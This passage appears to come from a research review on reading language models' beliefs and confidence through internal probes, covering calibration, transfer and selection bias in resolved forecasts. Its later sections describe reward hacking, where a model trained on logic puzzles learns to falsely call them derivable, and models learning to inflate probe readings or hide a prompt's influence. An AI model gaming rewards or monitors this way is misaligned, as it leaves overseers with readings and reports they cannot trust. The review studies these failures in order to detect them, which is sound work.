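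| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training, with a written worldview | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is a broad shift towards harmful behaviour after narrow training. Its row is not strictly comparable with the others, because its probe score covers historical atrocities while its behavioural rates cover 13 categories of statement. Still, the first row shows that a model can play a character convincingly while its probe scores barely move. In the second row, the model defended its statements about as often as the misaligned model did, but its probe score rose less than half as much. So the size of a change in the probe score does not reliably indicate how committed the model's behaviour is. The researchers also acknowledge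 that the probe may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, link a readout to behaviour more directly. A model might give the same support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They define the stability of a belief $P$ as

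$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x \text{ considered}},$$

where $x$ ranges over the other statements that the model does not reject and $t$ is the lowest probability among the statements that a probe classifies as beliefs. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, they read the activations for the sentence "Given $x$, $P$." They tested 12 models on three subjects. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations, or 30 of 36.

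This is evidence that the readout tracks something the models act on, and the test doesn't require outcomes. However, the same statements tended to be unusually fragile across different models, and the researchers concede that this could reflect the statements or the measurement. The statements also concern settled facts, so the result provides little evidence about beliefs on open questions.

### Combining planted beliefs with outcomes

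Planted-belief experiments deliberately give a model false beliefs, so researchers can tell whether a readout tracks belief or truth. But the planted beliefs are few, and the documents used to plant them present each fact as certain. Researchers did not try to plant a 70% belief in these experiments, so the results cannot show whether a reading of 0.7 corresponds to one. Outcomes can test the whole range of a readout's probabilities on naturally occurring uncertainties, but they cannot show whether a good score comes from the model's belief or from the type of question.

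An evaluator could use both methods on one question. For example, the evaluator could train a model on documents to make it believe that Westminster Magistrates' Court had closed for repairs in spring 2025, then apply a confidence probe, already tested on outcomes, to that court's name as the answer to the hearing question. If the model began to plan for a hearing at another court but the probe's reading for Westminster stayed the same, the probe would be measuring something other than the model's belief. No study seems to have done this.

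### Statements the model has no basis to judge

A probe trained only on true and false statements has a further problem with future events, because it can confidently classify statements that fit neither label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, whose three-class probe appears in the second section, tested two-class probes on statements about invented places, drugs and words. They let the probes abstain by using conformal prediction, which returns every label that remains plausible at a chosen error rate, and they counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one label remained. The two-class probes still often classified these statements confidently as true or false.

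On future events, such a probe could give 0.9 both to statements the model has good evidence for and to statements it has no evidence for. As the second section showed, rescaling could correct the average confidence but could not separate the two groups.

The three-class probe performed better on invented statements and transferred better between subjects. Across 16 models, the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so a low score for "true" is not the same as evidence for "false". Some of what the probe reads also affects what the model writes, since moving the activations along the probe's "true" direction changed the probability of the correct answer more than moving them along a simple two-class direction did (normalised effects of 0.44 and 0.16).

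But the third class may partly reflect strange names rather than missing knowledge. A question about a London court contains no strange names, so this class could miss it even if the model has no basis for choosing between courts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements are only a stand-in for missing knowledge, and suggest using text from after a model's training period instead. Post-cutoff questions could supply such statements if the evaluator separated questions with useful earlier evidence from questions without it.

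### Transfer between kinds of question

A probe that works well on one kind of question may not work on another. The trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, described in the first section, was close to chance on grade-school mathematics problems. The same probe worked well on single sums such as 5 plus 2, so the presence of numbers alone does not explain the failure. Unlike the sums, the problems require several steps. When the researchers trained separate probes on their smaller datasets, the directions were mostly orthogonal, which suggests that some of them captured features specific to one dataset.

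Two newer studies tested transfer between other tasks. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and applied them to other datasets. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used trivia and a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its probes predicted how the model would verify its own answers, rather than whether those answers were correct.

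| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Trivia | Single sums | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| | Trivia | Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| | Trivia | Grade-school problems | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | TruthfulQA | Three other datasets, averaged | 0.39 to 0.66 |
| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval, a hallucination test | 0.18 to 0.47 |
| *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* | Sentence task | Trivia | 0.93 |
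| | Trivia | Sentence task | 0.59 |

An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than no information, because someone who trusted the probe would tend to prefer the wrong answers. A new probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the information, but along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one the first probe had learned. The last two rows show that a probe can transfer from one dataset to another but not back, so an evaluator has to test transfer from the probe's training questions to the questions it will be used on.

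Transfer works better between similar datasets. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes carried over reasonably well to new datasets within one domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently across domains. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern for factual recall, logic and mathematics.

A more elaborate readout doesn't always help. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked how a probe's readings change during a model's written reasoning. On categories of mathematics problems left out of training, this beat a single reading in 38 of 49 cases, by 6.3 points on average. In transfer between two mathematics datasets, it gave no gain for any of the five Qwen and Llama models. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) also points out that one of these datasets, MATH, was public before developers trained the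 models in an earlier probe study, so some of that probe's apparent success may come from detecting memorised answers.

Training on more varied questions is the most promising remedy. When *The Confidence Manifold* trained probes on three datasets together and tested them on a fourth, AUROC rose by 23 to 42 percentage points for the three models whose gains it details. This suggests training probes for research claims on resolved questions from several fields and testing them on a field left out of training. There seem to be no published tests of whether a probe trained on news forecasts works on research claims. The July 2026 forecasting probe was less well calibrated even on questions from an unfamiliar news outlet.

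### From resolved forecasts to open research claims

The case for relying on a readout for unresolved research claims is an argument by analogy. A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question that resolved after its release. If a readout predicts which of the model's answers to such questions are correct, it must use something other than recall of the outcomes. Judging a research claim also means working from incomplete evidence, so the same readout should help there.

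Questions that resolve tend to have clear criteria and short deadlines, so they are not a random sample. For example, a claim that accuracy improved is easier to resolve than a claim about why it improved (see the section on research findings). Let $S$ be 1 if a claim resolves and 0 if it does not. An outcome test estimates $P(\text{correct} \mid r, S=1)$, the accuracy of resolved claims with reading $r$. To trust an open claim, we need $P(\text{correct} \mid r, S=0)$, which can be very different.

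Suppose 30% of the claims with a reading of 0.8 resolve, and 80% of those prove correct. The other 70% could all be wrong or all be right, so the accuracy of the whole group could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. Adding more claims of the kind that resolve easily would not narrow this range. One might expect the group's accuracy to be below 80%, because researchers tend to test the claims they find promising.

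The best reply is to test a random sample of the claims nobody would otherwise have tested. If 30 of 50 proved correct, the estimate for the untested claims would be 60%, give or take 14 points, and the estimate for the whole group would be 66%. A cheaper check is to compare claims that took different lengths of time to resolve. If, at the same reading, claims that took eighteen months were correct as often as claims that took three, it would be more plausible that the readout also works on claims still open. Neither method covers claims that no experiment could settle, such as the claim that a problem is important, so the argument that the readout works on those rests only on analogy.

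The other objection is that further training may change what a probe measures, even if that training doesn't use the probe. In the role-play study, emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction, leaving a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 between the old and new directions, where 1 means identical. Sturgeon and colleagues trained new probes for this reason, although the old ones gave similar or larger shifts.

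Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given rules. The model received a reward of $b$ for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, and $r$ for answering "underivable" with a list that a checker accepted. Its lists passed 77% of the time at the start, so on an underivable puzzle the false answer had a higher average reward whenever $b > 0.77r$. With such rewards, training usually led the model to call nearly every puzzle derivable. The researchers could still read the true answer from the activations with a linear probe fitted before this training. An internal readout can therefore remain informative after training has made a model's statements unreliable, at least on a narrow task where the reward did not depend on the probe.

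Rewarding a model for a probe's reading is riskier, because the model may learn to change the reading without changing what the reading is meant to measure. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested this with probes for toxic text. The probes still detected toxicity after the model was trained on preferences between pairs of responses, but not after ordinary supervised training. New probes trained afterwards consistently detected it with high accuracy. Toxicity is easy to label from the text, but training a new correctness probe requires more resolved questions, and training a new belief probe requires more planted beliefs.

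Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* when they trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct false claims. The probes read the original model's activations as it processed the new model's text. With monitoring and a choice among 32 candidate corrections, the method reduced hallucinations by 58%, and 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model's own lower tendency to hallucinate. The new model could influence the reward only through what it wrote, but it could still learn to write text that the probes rate too highly. The readings also describe how the original model processes the text, so they may not show what the new model believes.

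Sutradhar and Roger had a similar problem with a behavioural measure. They trained their model further, rewarding it for acting on the false fact and never mentioning the prompt as its source. The belief rate rose, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. The reward did not include their Jacobian lens, so the lens provided a separate check.

The best reply to this objection is therefore to keep at least one probe out of training and test it again on questions that resolve afterwards. If training has broken the link between the readings and correctness, the new outcomes should show it, but only for the kinds of claims that resolve. If a developer rewards a model for high readings on open research claims, the readings can rise without the claims getting any better, and no outcome will correct them.
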